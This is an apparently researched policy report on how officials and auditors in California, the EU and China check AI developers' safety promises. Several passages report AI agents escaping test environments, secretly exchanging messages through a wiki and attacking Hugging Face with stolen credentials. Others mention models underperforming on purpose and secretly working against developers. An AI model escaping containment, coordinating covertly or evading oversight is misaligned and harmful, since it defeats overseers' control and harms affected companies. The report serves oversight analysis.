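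The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No state action on the allegation had become public by early December 2026. The state may have agreed with OpenAI, or it may still be investigating in private.

### What did the attorney general act on?

In late September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena, and his office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that its AI agents had escaped.

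The title page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still be relevant, because California's unfair-competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other laws. But the state's investigation began after a company was hacked, not after someone found a gap in OpenAI's filings.

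Bonta's office says the full scope of the problem is unknown because OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But OpenAI says it has published detailed technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

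### Did the July models reach "Critical"?

The attack also raised the question of whether OpenAI should have stopped developing the models involved. Several safety experts thought the models might have reached the Critical level, as Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without human help:

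- find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal

The models exploited at least one previously unknown flaw, but this doesn't show that they could do the same to many well-defended systems. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at Critical, but he acknowledged some room for dispute. The framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels", and this wording might require more serious flaws than the ones the models used.

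The second description fits the attack better, because no human told the models to attack Hugging Face. But the models relied partly on stolen credentials, which is an old technique, and people could disagree about how well defended Hugging Face was. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. The Next Web reported in August that OpenAI had slowed work on a model called Astra because of critical cyber risk.

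OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had "specified" safeguards and security standards for that level. Read literally, this would let OpenAI resume work once it had written the standards, even if it had not put them into practice.

OpenAI's February explanation also became harder to use. The company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, High for cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so on OpenAI's own reading the safeguards for heavy internal use should have applied. Johnston asked publicly where they were. Outsiders would need OpenAI's internal records to tell whether the safeguards failed or never existed.

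### Do developers keep their promises?

Few researchers have measured whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this is partly because the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised outside audits are lacking. It cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies had kept some commitments much better than others.

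*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) studied how developers change their safety commitments. It collected 43 versions of 12 developers' safety frameworks and traced individual commitments through 12 revisions. For eight of these revisions, the developer had published some account of what it changed. The other four were by xAI, which published no account of its changes.

The eight revisions included 392 changes that affected what developers had promised. Readers could fully identify only 36% of these changes from the developers' own accounts. For another 34%, the accounts mentioned the general type of commitment but not what had happened to it, and they omitted the remaining 30%. For example, Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold partly as a model doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress. It removed the figure and the dates while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

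When developers changed an existing commitment, 75% of the time they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document. They failed to announce 70% of these changes clearly, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, and if those are included, just under half of all changes loosened a commitment.

Developers failed to clearly identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after. Eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect, but they show no sign that requiring developers to justify changes made those changes easier to see.

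Zhu's figures depend on judgement, and he checked his coding with versions of Claude, not a second person. Claude is a language model made by Anthropic, one of the developers he studied. Most of the disagreements between Zhu and the models were about whether a developer had announced a change fully or only vaguely, so the figure for changes left out of announcements entirely (30%) is more reliable than the figure for changes announced vaguely (34%). The study also can't show whether developers ran the tests that remained in their plans.

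### Vague plans and changing plans

SB 53 gives a developer a reason to make its promises vague. A developer that promises to test a model on 500 questions about biological weapons and uses only 300 has broken its framework, but almost any test would satisfy a promise of "appropriate testing". Johnston described the act as requiring a developer to do little more than adopt a safety plan of its choice and be honest about it.

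A developer can also change its plan. SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change, so one could drop a safeguard, release a model the next day and publish the new plan weeks later. In the meantime, outsiders would compare its conduct with a plan it no longer followed. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development.

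Outsiders may also have to work out which plan is legally binding. Zhu notes that Anthropic has both its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, which closely follows SB 53's wording. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so readers can't check its published list of changes against the old texts.

The best argument for publication is that it lets outsiders catch contradictions, and the Codex dispute supports it. A small watchdog group with no legal powers compared two of OpenAI's publications and raised a serious question within days. In July, it could also hold OpenAI to the answer it gave in February. Publication also lets outsiders see when a plan is vague, so a regulator or investor can ask why a developer won't commit to a number. The Midas Project records edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced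 ones, so a developer can't count on changing its policy unnoticed.

But the Midas Project could make its case only because OpenAI had written a fairly specific promise and then admitted in the system card that its monitoring fell short. Ten months later, no official had publicly decided which reading was right.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to their safety plans and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. The EU's code of practice already requires signatories to explain how and why they changed their plans, but a general description can be enough. A full list would save watchdogs from comparing versions line by line. To find out whether a developer ran the tests it kept in its plan, someone would still need its test records or an employee willing to talk.

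## What can officials demand and test for themselves?

Officials in the European Union and China can test AI models themselves instead of relying on what developers choose to publish. The European Commission can also demand a developer's test records. In China, a company must pass a safety assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public, and officials put their own questions to the model. The Commission's powers cover more kinds of danger than China's system, which mostly checks whether a model produces forbidden content. But the Commission has had those powers only since August 2026, while China has run its system since 2023.

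### The Commission's four powers

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data (Article 53). Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents (Article 55). The act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and developers count their own operations, as they do in California. The European Commission says providers must notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so this duty can begin before release.

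The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. The act gives the Commission four main powers:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can demand documents and anything else it needs to check compliance.
2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** It can test the model itself or appoint independent experts, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code.
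3. **Order changes (Article 93).** It can tell a provider to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU.
4. **Impose fines (Article 101).** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mondaq, each request must set a deadline and warn of possible fines, and the AI Office can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. Before issuing an order, the office usually holds a "structured dialogue" in which the provider can offer commitments (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission can make those commitments binding, so it could turn a vague promise of "appropriate testing" into an enforceable promise to run a particular test by a particular date.

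A provider can also be fined for giving a false, incomplete or misleading answer, or for refusing access to its model. A developer that skipped a test must therefore either admit the omission or conceal it and risk a second penalty. Officials may find it easier to prove that an answer was false than to prove that the missing test mattered.

Articles 91 to 93 don't provide for inspections of a developer's premises, so officials assessing a model have to work from documents, the provider's answers and their own tests. Mondaq describes a power to inspect premises and interview people, but it applies to certain finished AI systems, including those made by the same company as the underlying model.

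The AI Office prefers to start with informal technical discussions with providers, which the Commission calls its "first tool of choice" for assessing compliance. The Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed its code of practice. Engineers may speak more openly in these discussions than in a legal reply. But the discussions are private, so outsiders can't tell whether officials found a skipped test and let the developer fix it quietly.

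### The first requests

The best evidence suggests that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers of general-purpose AI ("GPAI"), so he was well placed to know. Mondaq gives 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date may come from a LinkedIn post that Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen published that weekend. A spokesman confirmed the requests on 1 September, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

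One set of questions covered safety and security, including independent testing and how companies monitor their models after release. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside experts should evaluate a model, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. If the companies all use this guidance to answer, officials can compare the answers and see which companies left something out.

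The other set asked about copyright and training-data summaries. TVN24 quotes Virkkunen as saying that about 20 companies received it and about ten received the safety questions, which fits the spokesman's total of more than 30 for both sets. Mondaq says the copyright set alone went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, but it probably mistook the combined total for the copyright figure.

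These copyright requests show how officials can catch a missing document. Providers must publish the summary, so the AI Office could presumably find missing ones by checking company websites. A major data source left out of a published summary would be much harder to spot, and the AI Office might have to demand internal records to find it.

Mätzler says the August letters were titled "Simple request for information", but the word "simple" probably doesn't make the requests about general-purpose models optional. Mondaq describes those requests as binding and says a provider can be fined for ignoring one. For the AI systems that the AI Office supervises, Mondaq says a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply.

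The Commission at first refused to name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that it left out some providers because it already had close contact with them. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It is unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic received theirs in August or later.

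On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The office asked how many times their models had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Officials were still analysing the companies' first answers.

In November Virkkunen told reporters that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations. This suggests it had not yet opened a formal investigation against either company, although some news reports in October had called these requests an investigation.

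### Incident reports that arrive late or not at all

The November questions also exposed a weakness in the reporting duty. Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had submitted incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes didn't know what their AI agents were doing. A company can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so officials who rely on incident reports also rely on how well the company monitors its models.

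Even when a company files a report, outsiders can't tell whether it did so on time. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report. Article 55 requires such reports "without undue delay", but the Commission's spokesman would not say when this one had arrived. Cornelißen notes that, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it. If the Commission gets OpenAI's internal messages, it can compare the date the leaders learned of the incident with the date the report arrived.

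### Does the act cover models still in testing?

The two companies may dispute whether the act applies to the incidents they disclosed in July. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Legal experts therefore doubt that it covers these incidents, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

A Commission official took a different view, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This reading could lead to the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

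Without the Commission's reading, a developer could avoid the rules by keeping its most dangerous model in permanent testing. But under that reading, officials can step in only after the model has escaped. A developer could neglect the containment of its test environment for months without breaching the act, which would apply only once an agent reached somebody else's server. The providers' duty to notify the Commission about models in development helps a little, since officials can at least learn that such a model exists.

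The Commission can avoid some of this dispute by asking about models already on sale. If a released model was involved in an incident, officials can ask how the provider tests and monitors it. The reporting duty in California's SB 53 largely did not cover the Hugging Face attack, but the Commission can ask follow-up questions about an incident without first showing that the developer broke a rule.

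### The wait for Claude Mythos

In May 2026, European officials did not yet have the power to demand access to AI models. The European Commission had by then held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. A spokesman would not say whether the Commission had formally asked for Mythos.

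The UK's AI Security Institute had already tested Mythos, although no British law gave it the right to. The institute had built up staff and experience testing models under voluntary agreements. The EU had a detailed law, but its powers to enforce that law did not start until August, and the EU had not yet decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's offer.

Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA didn't get the model, Claude Mythos 5, until September (Gouin-Peyrot, *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Selected partners had already been using it for three months (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later*, 2026). ENISA got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in about a week.

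The Commission had held its new powers for more than five weeks when Mythos arrived. Anthropic may have completed the arrangement partly because of those powers, but there is no public sign that the Commission used Article 92 to get it. ENISA doesn't enforce the AI Act, so its tests are not a formal evaluation of whether Anthropic complied.

Officials with a legal right of access still have to decide where to test the model. If they use Anthropic's servers, Anthropic could see their questions, and they would have to trust it to supply the same model its customers use. If they run the model on their own computers, they need a copy of its weights, which a thief could steal from a government building. Journalists asked the Commission in May how it would protect a model like Mythos, and the spokesman gave no specifics.

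The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment, citing the German technology site Heise. It hasn't given an opening date. Officials will also need people who can design a difficult test and recognise when a model is performing badly on purpose. Virkkunen told TVN24 that evaluating advanced models was getting harder and required a high level of expertise and enough time.

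### Scientists, insiders and business customers

The Commission has recruited some of that expertise. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser, The Brussels Times reports. Under Article 90, the panel can formally alert the AI Office to a model that poses a specific risk across the EU, which can lead to an evaluation. Virkkunen convened the panel on 9 October to discuss the recent escapes. Its members can tell officials which records to ask for, but they don't work inside the companies, so they may not know what went wrong there.

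Employees are more likely to know, and the AI Office has opened an anonymous channel for them. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that engineers, contractors, compliance staff and others with a professional connection to a provider can send a report through a secure inbox in any EU language. They can follow its progress and answer questions without giving their names. If an engineer reported that the company never ran a test described in its documents, for example, the AI Office could ask for that test's logs instead of asking a general question about safety.

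The company may still be able to guess who made an anonymous report if officials ask for the logs and only four people knew about the missing test. The AI Office could reduce this risk by requesting several sets of logs at once, but it would then have more to read.

Companies that build products on someone else's model have a separate channel for complaints under Article 89(2). They must identify themselves, explain why they qualify and make a reasoned case that the model's provider broke the rules. These companies are well placed to notice missing technical documentation because they need it for their own products. They are less likely to know whether the provider tested if the model could help with biological weapons, and they may hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

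The AI Office also has a general complaints tool for the public, but it doesn't accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55. None of the three channels was designed for researchers with no professional connection to a provider, though they could still write to the AI Office or publish the evidence, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI.

### Registration before launch in China

China requires companies to approach officials first. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a safety assessment and register. In practice, this includes most public chatbots. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

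An application goes through the following steps:

1. The company tests its training data and its model's answers, or hires a specialist firm to do so.
2. It sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, together with its test questions and list of blocked keywords.
3. The provincial office checks the documents and tries out the model.
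4. The CAC in Beijing makes the final decision and publishes the names of the services it has registered.

A company that only connects its app to an already registered model can use a shorter procedure at the provincial office. This saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times, but they may see less of what the app's developer has changed, such as added instructions or filters.

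The officials' own testing can be demanding. In July 2024 the Financial Times described an AI company in Hangzhou whose model failed a test that a CAC team ran at its office. The company said the reason wasn't very clear and it had to ask other companies what to change. It passed on the second attempt, but the process took months. This is one company's account, but it shows that officials do more than read the application.

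Chinese officials can still inspect a service after registration. The provider must then explain where its training data came from, how workers labelled the data and how its algorithms work. This power is similar to the one in Article 91, although officials' main leverage comes earlier, when the company can't yet lawfully launch.

### Sample sizes and pass marks

The current national standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It built on a technical document from February 2024 called TC260-003. The "T" marks a recommended standard, but companies that want to register have good reason to treat it as compulsory. Its main tests are as follows:

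| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

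The last test includes questions that the model ought to answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse everything sensitive.

These pass marks limit how often a model gives unacceptable answers, but not how harmful those answers are. A model can fail 100 of the 1,000 test questions and still pass. A model that gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 questions has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of giving at least one during the test, and it would still pass if it did.

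A company could also repeat the test until it passed by chance. A model whose answers are acceptable 89% of the time should fail, but a random sample of 1,000 answers will reach the 90% pass mark about 17% of the time. A company that drew five fresh samples would have roughly a 60% chance of at least one pass to put in its application. The provincial office asks its own questions, which makes repeated testing less useful as long as the company can't predict them.

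The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers threats to "core socialist values", including content that undermines the state or promotes terrorism, violence or pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. The assessment combines political censorship with protections that many other countries would recognise.

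It has no separate test for whether a model can plan a cyberattack, help design a biological weapon, deceive its developer or escape from a test environment. Some dangerous answers might fail under the headings for terrorism or national security. But a question-and-answer test wouldn't show what a model can do when it works alone for days with access to a computer, which is how OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face. A Chinese company can pass every test in the table without anyone checking what its model can do on its own.

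### Services that never apply

The CAC had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. Apps must display the name and registration number of the model they use, so users, competitors and app stores can check whether a service is on the public list, and officials can search for chatbots that aren't. A company could display another company's number, but the CAC can ask the real holder whether it supplies the app.

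Officials have acted against companies that skipped the process. In 2024 the authorities in Chongqing warned a company that had offered a ChatGPT-based service without a safety assessment and told it to stop. In 2025 the CAC ran a national campaign against unregistered services and other violations, and in the first stage officials took action against more than 3,500 AI products. That total includes products targeted for other reasons, such as tools for undressing people in photographs, so it doesn't show how many companies had failed to register.

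Under the interim measures, officials can issue warnings, criticize companies publicly, order them to correct problems and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They have to use other laws to impose fines. A warning may do little harm to a small company selling access to a foreign chatbot, and the company could reopen under a new name. A large Chinese developer has much more to lose from a suspension because it can't easily hide a service with millions of users.

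### What does each system catch?

| Failure | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| A missing document | The AI Office can see that a public summary is missing and can demand internal records | The provincial office can hold up an incomplete application |
| A failed or skipped test | Officials can request the results or test the model themselves | Officials test the model's answers before launch |
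| A service that never applied | Providers need no approval to launch, so officials have to notice that the duties apply | The service is missing from the public register |
| A dangerous ability | Providers must look for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control | The national standard has no separate test |

China is better than the EU at finding companies that don't report themselves, because its duty to register depends on whether the public can use the service, which anyone can check. The EU's duties for the most dangerous models depend on how the models were trained, which is hidden from outsiders. If a provider trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and told nobody, the AI Office might learn about it from the model's performance, a chip purchase or an employee. The EU could reduce this problem by requiring every provider of a general-purpose model to complete a simple registration,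 without having to wait for approval.

China also checks each public service before launch, while the AI Office has to choose which providers to question. Checking every service takes many officials, and it works partly because the test is short and much the same for everyone. A serious test for hacking ability can take days of computing and specialist work, and Hardwareluxx notes that Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs to find three incidents. Provincial offices could hardly run such tests on hundreds of services a year, but they could reserve them for the few most capable models.

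The European system is better suited to finding a skipped safety test, because officials can ask for the logs of any test the act requires. It is still unknown whether they do this well. By early November the Commission had publicly described requests for information but no stronger action. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects more orders to fix problems than large fines in the first year.

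Both systems leave a gap for unreleased models. China's registration rules don't apply to them, and the Commission's official accepts that the AI Act doesn't govern testing unless the model gets out. OpenAI could therefore have run its July test in China or the EU without an official first checking whether the test environment was secure.

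## Do independent auditors find what developers leave out?

Nobody yet knows how often independent auditors catch AI developers skipping safety steps. So far, auditors have mostly worked by invitation, and developers have decided what to show them. The best evidence on whether this control affects what auditors report comes from India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors at several hundred factories. Auditors hired by the factories missed or hid most violations. When the factories no longer chose or paid their auditors, the auditors reported far more honestly and the factories cut their pollution.

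### What would an auditor check?

Suppose a developer's safety framework promises to ask each new model 500 questions about biological weapons, and to add a filter if the model gives useful answers to more than 5% of them. An auditor would have to find out:

1. **Did the developer run the test?** The logs should show 500 questions, put to the version of the model that the developer released, before the release.
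2. **Did the result trigger the safeguard?** If the model gave useful answers to 40 questions, or 8%, someone should have ordered the filter.
3. **Does the filter work?** The auditor has to try to get past it.

An auditor can establish whether the test took place, and whether anyone acted on the result, mostly from logs, emails and minutes. Testing the model itself, by trying to defeat the filter, takes more skill and much deeper access. Each method can miss what the other finds. An auditor who reviewed only documents would pass a developer that asked all 500 questions and installed a useless filter. If the auditor tested only the model, they could discover that the filter was useless without learning that the developer had asked only 300 questions.

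In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor inside OpenAI could have determined which safeguards the company had in place for internal use. But OpenAI and its critics disagreed mainly about what OpenAI's rule meant. The auditor would have had to choose an interpretation, and an auditor that hopes to be hired again has a reason to favor the client's.

### California's two laws

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 requires auditors to register with the state, and SB 813 creates an optional higher credential for them. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

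From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit" in California, which is a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq. They may not review their own earlier work, or accept an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Each report must state whether the company followed its internal safety standards, so an auditor who found 300 questions in the logs when the company had promised 500 in its plan would have to report the shortfall.

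The auditor gives the report to the company it audited, and the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) mentions no duty to send the state a copy. The digest also shows that legislators weakened an independence rule. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit.

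Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. A developer may pay its verifier reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result, according to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This rules out a bonus for a clean report but doesn't stop the developer from hiring a different verifier the next year.

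Verifiers must report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, governance and funding, but the law does not require them to report what they found at any particular developer. An earlier version would have set up a state commission to publish minimum and advanced safety standards, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law has no commission, and applicants propose the tests and measures they intend to use.

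SB 813 gives developers one reason to volunteer for audits. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI model, the fact that the developer had an audit that met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq describes the exact meaning as unclear but suggests that courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The wording refers to whether an audit took place, not to its result, so a developer could cite an audit whose warnings it had ignored. The other side would presumably demand to see the report, so developers also have a reason to prefer lenient audits.

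### What California might require next

On 18 September, Newsom ordered the agency to move faster. It must publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027 (Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*). Newsom also asked officials and outside experts whether the state should make frontier developers host a verifier on site for regular audits, and whether a verifier should check the safety documents developers file (Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026)).

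California's proposal, published in November, went well beyond the September laws. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and release, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Verifiers would need a licence and enough access to test the models, and they would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state would consider assigning auditors to developers itself, which would prevent a developer from rewarding a lenient auditor with more work.

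All of this needs legislation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required annual independent audits and let the attorney general read the full reports.

### Illinois and the White House accord

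An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. Yearly audits are infrequent compared with the pace of releases. If a developer releases models throughout the year and the auditor arrives each January, the auditor will discover a skipped test about six months after the release on average. The audit could still deter developers from skipping tests if they expect the auditor to look back at every release and someone to act on the findings.

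The only federal commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and not legally enforceable, so a company that never appointed an auditor would mainly risk embarrassment.

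### Evaluators inside the labs

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four groups, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes:

- **Apollo Research** will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
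- **METR** will assess alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.
- **Transluce** will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- **Goodfire** will send researchers to work at OpenAI and analyse models while they are training.

OpenAI promises evaluators "deep access", which may include unreleased models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on the task. That is far more than any American law gives outsiders today. But OpenAI chose the groups and agreed the tasks with them, and none of the four tasks checks whether OpenAI followed every step in its safety framework. Transluce's task comes closest. It may find that OpenAI lacks a test it should have, but that is different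 from finding that OpenAI skipped a test it had promised. Goodfire will publish its findings, although they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

An outside investigator can learn a lot with a company's help. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The inquiry used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026). METR ran the analysis using a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but an investigator that depends on the company for both evidence and computing power would find it hard to continue if the company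 stopped cooperating.

New York's new AI testing programme uses more than 80 scientists and the state's own computing power, so developers don't choose the testers or supply their equipment. However, the scientists can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

| Scheme | Who picks the auditor | Access | Who sees the findings | Position in early December 2026 |
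|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | The developer | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer | Signed; registry and verifier criteria due in 2027 |
| California's November proposals | Possibly the state | Enough to test the models | State regulators, unredacted | Need legislation |
| OpenAI's evaluators | OpenAI | Unreleased models, code, data and staff, depending on the task | OpenAI, with public reports to follow | Agreements signed |
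| New York's testing programme | The state | Public material | State officials | Launched |

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, many polluting factories have to send the regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory normally hired and paid its own auditor. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

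They took 473 factories and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. At those factories:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee
- other engineers went back and repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their figures were accurate.

The remaining factories kept their existing audit arrangements. Their auditors reported that 7% of them exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors falsified some of them.

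Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully on the factories that hadn't hired them, so the false reports did not come from a lack of skill. The factories also reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

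The researchers introduced the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one achieved. A government that copied only the random assignment, without the repeat measurements, might achieve much less.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors face almost the same conflict of interest. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them, CalMatters reports. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators, because companies now either test themselves or choose the outsiders who test them. This body would closely resemble Gujarat's central fund. California's experts suggested a surcharge on auditors' fees, but they would spend the money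 on a public computing service.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder for AI than it was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke from a chimney. Apollo looks for deceptive behaviour and Goodfire studies what happens inside a model, so a regulator couldn't swap one for the other. Auditors assigned by a regulator would also still feel some pressure to please developers, because an evaluator sent to OpenAI may later want the company's help with its own research.

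People who understand these models also move between the companies, the auditors and the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. Of the 18 writers and advisers credited on that report, one has since joined Anthropic, one OpenAI and one the California office that receives incident reports. Another works at Transluce. A strict ban on past and future ties to AI companies might leave the state with hardly anyone to license as an auditor.

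Even evaluators with no money at stake face questions about their independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long worried about AI risk. An official who assigns auditors will have to defend the list both to people who think the auditors exaggerate the danger and to people who think they are too close to the companies.

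The biggest difference between pollution audits and AI audits is how reliably the auditor can measure the result. Two engineers can put probes in the same chimney and compare their readings with a legal limit, but evaluators testing the same AI model may disagree because one wrote better questions or let the model work for longer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) says it is still notoriously difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. It would be unfair to cut an auditor's pay for disagreeing with a second test when nobody knows which result is right.

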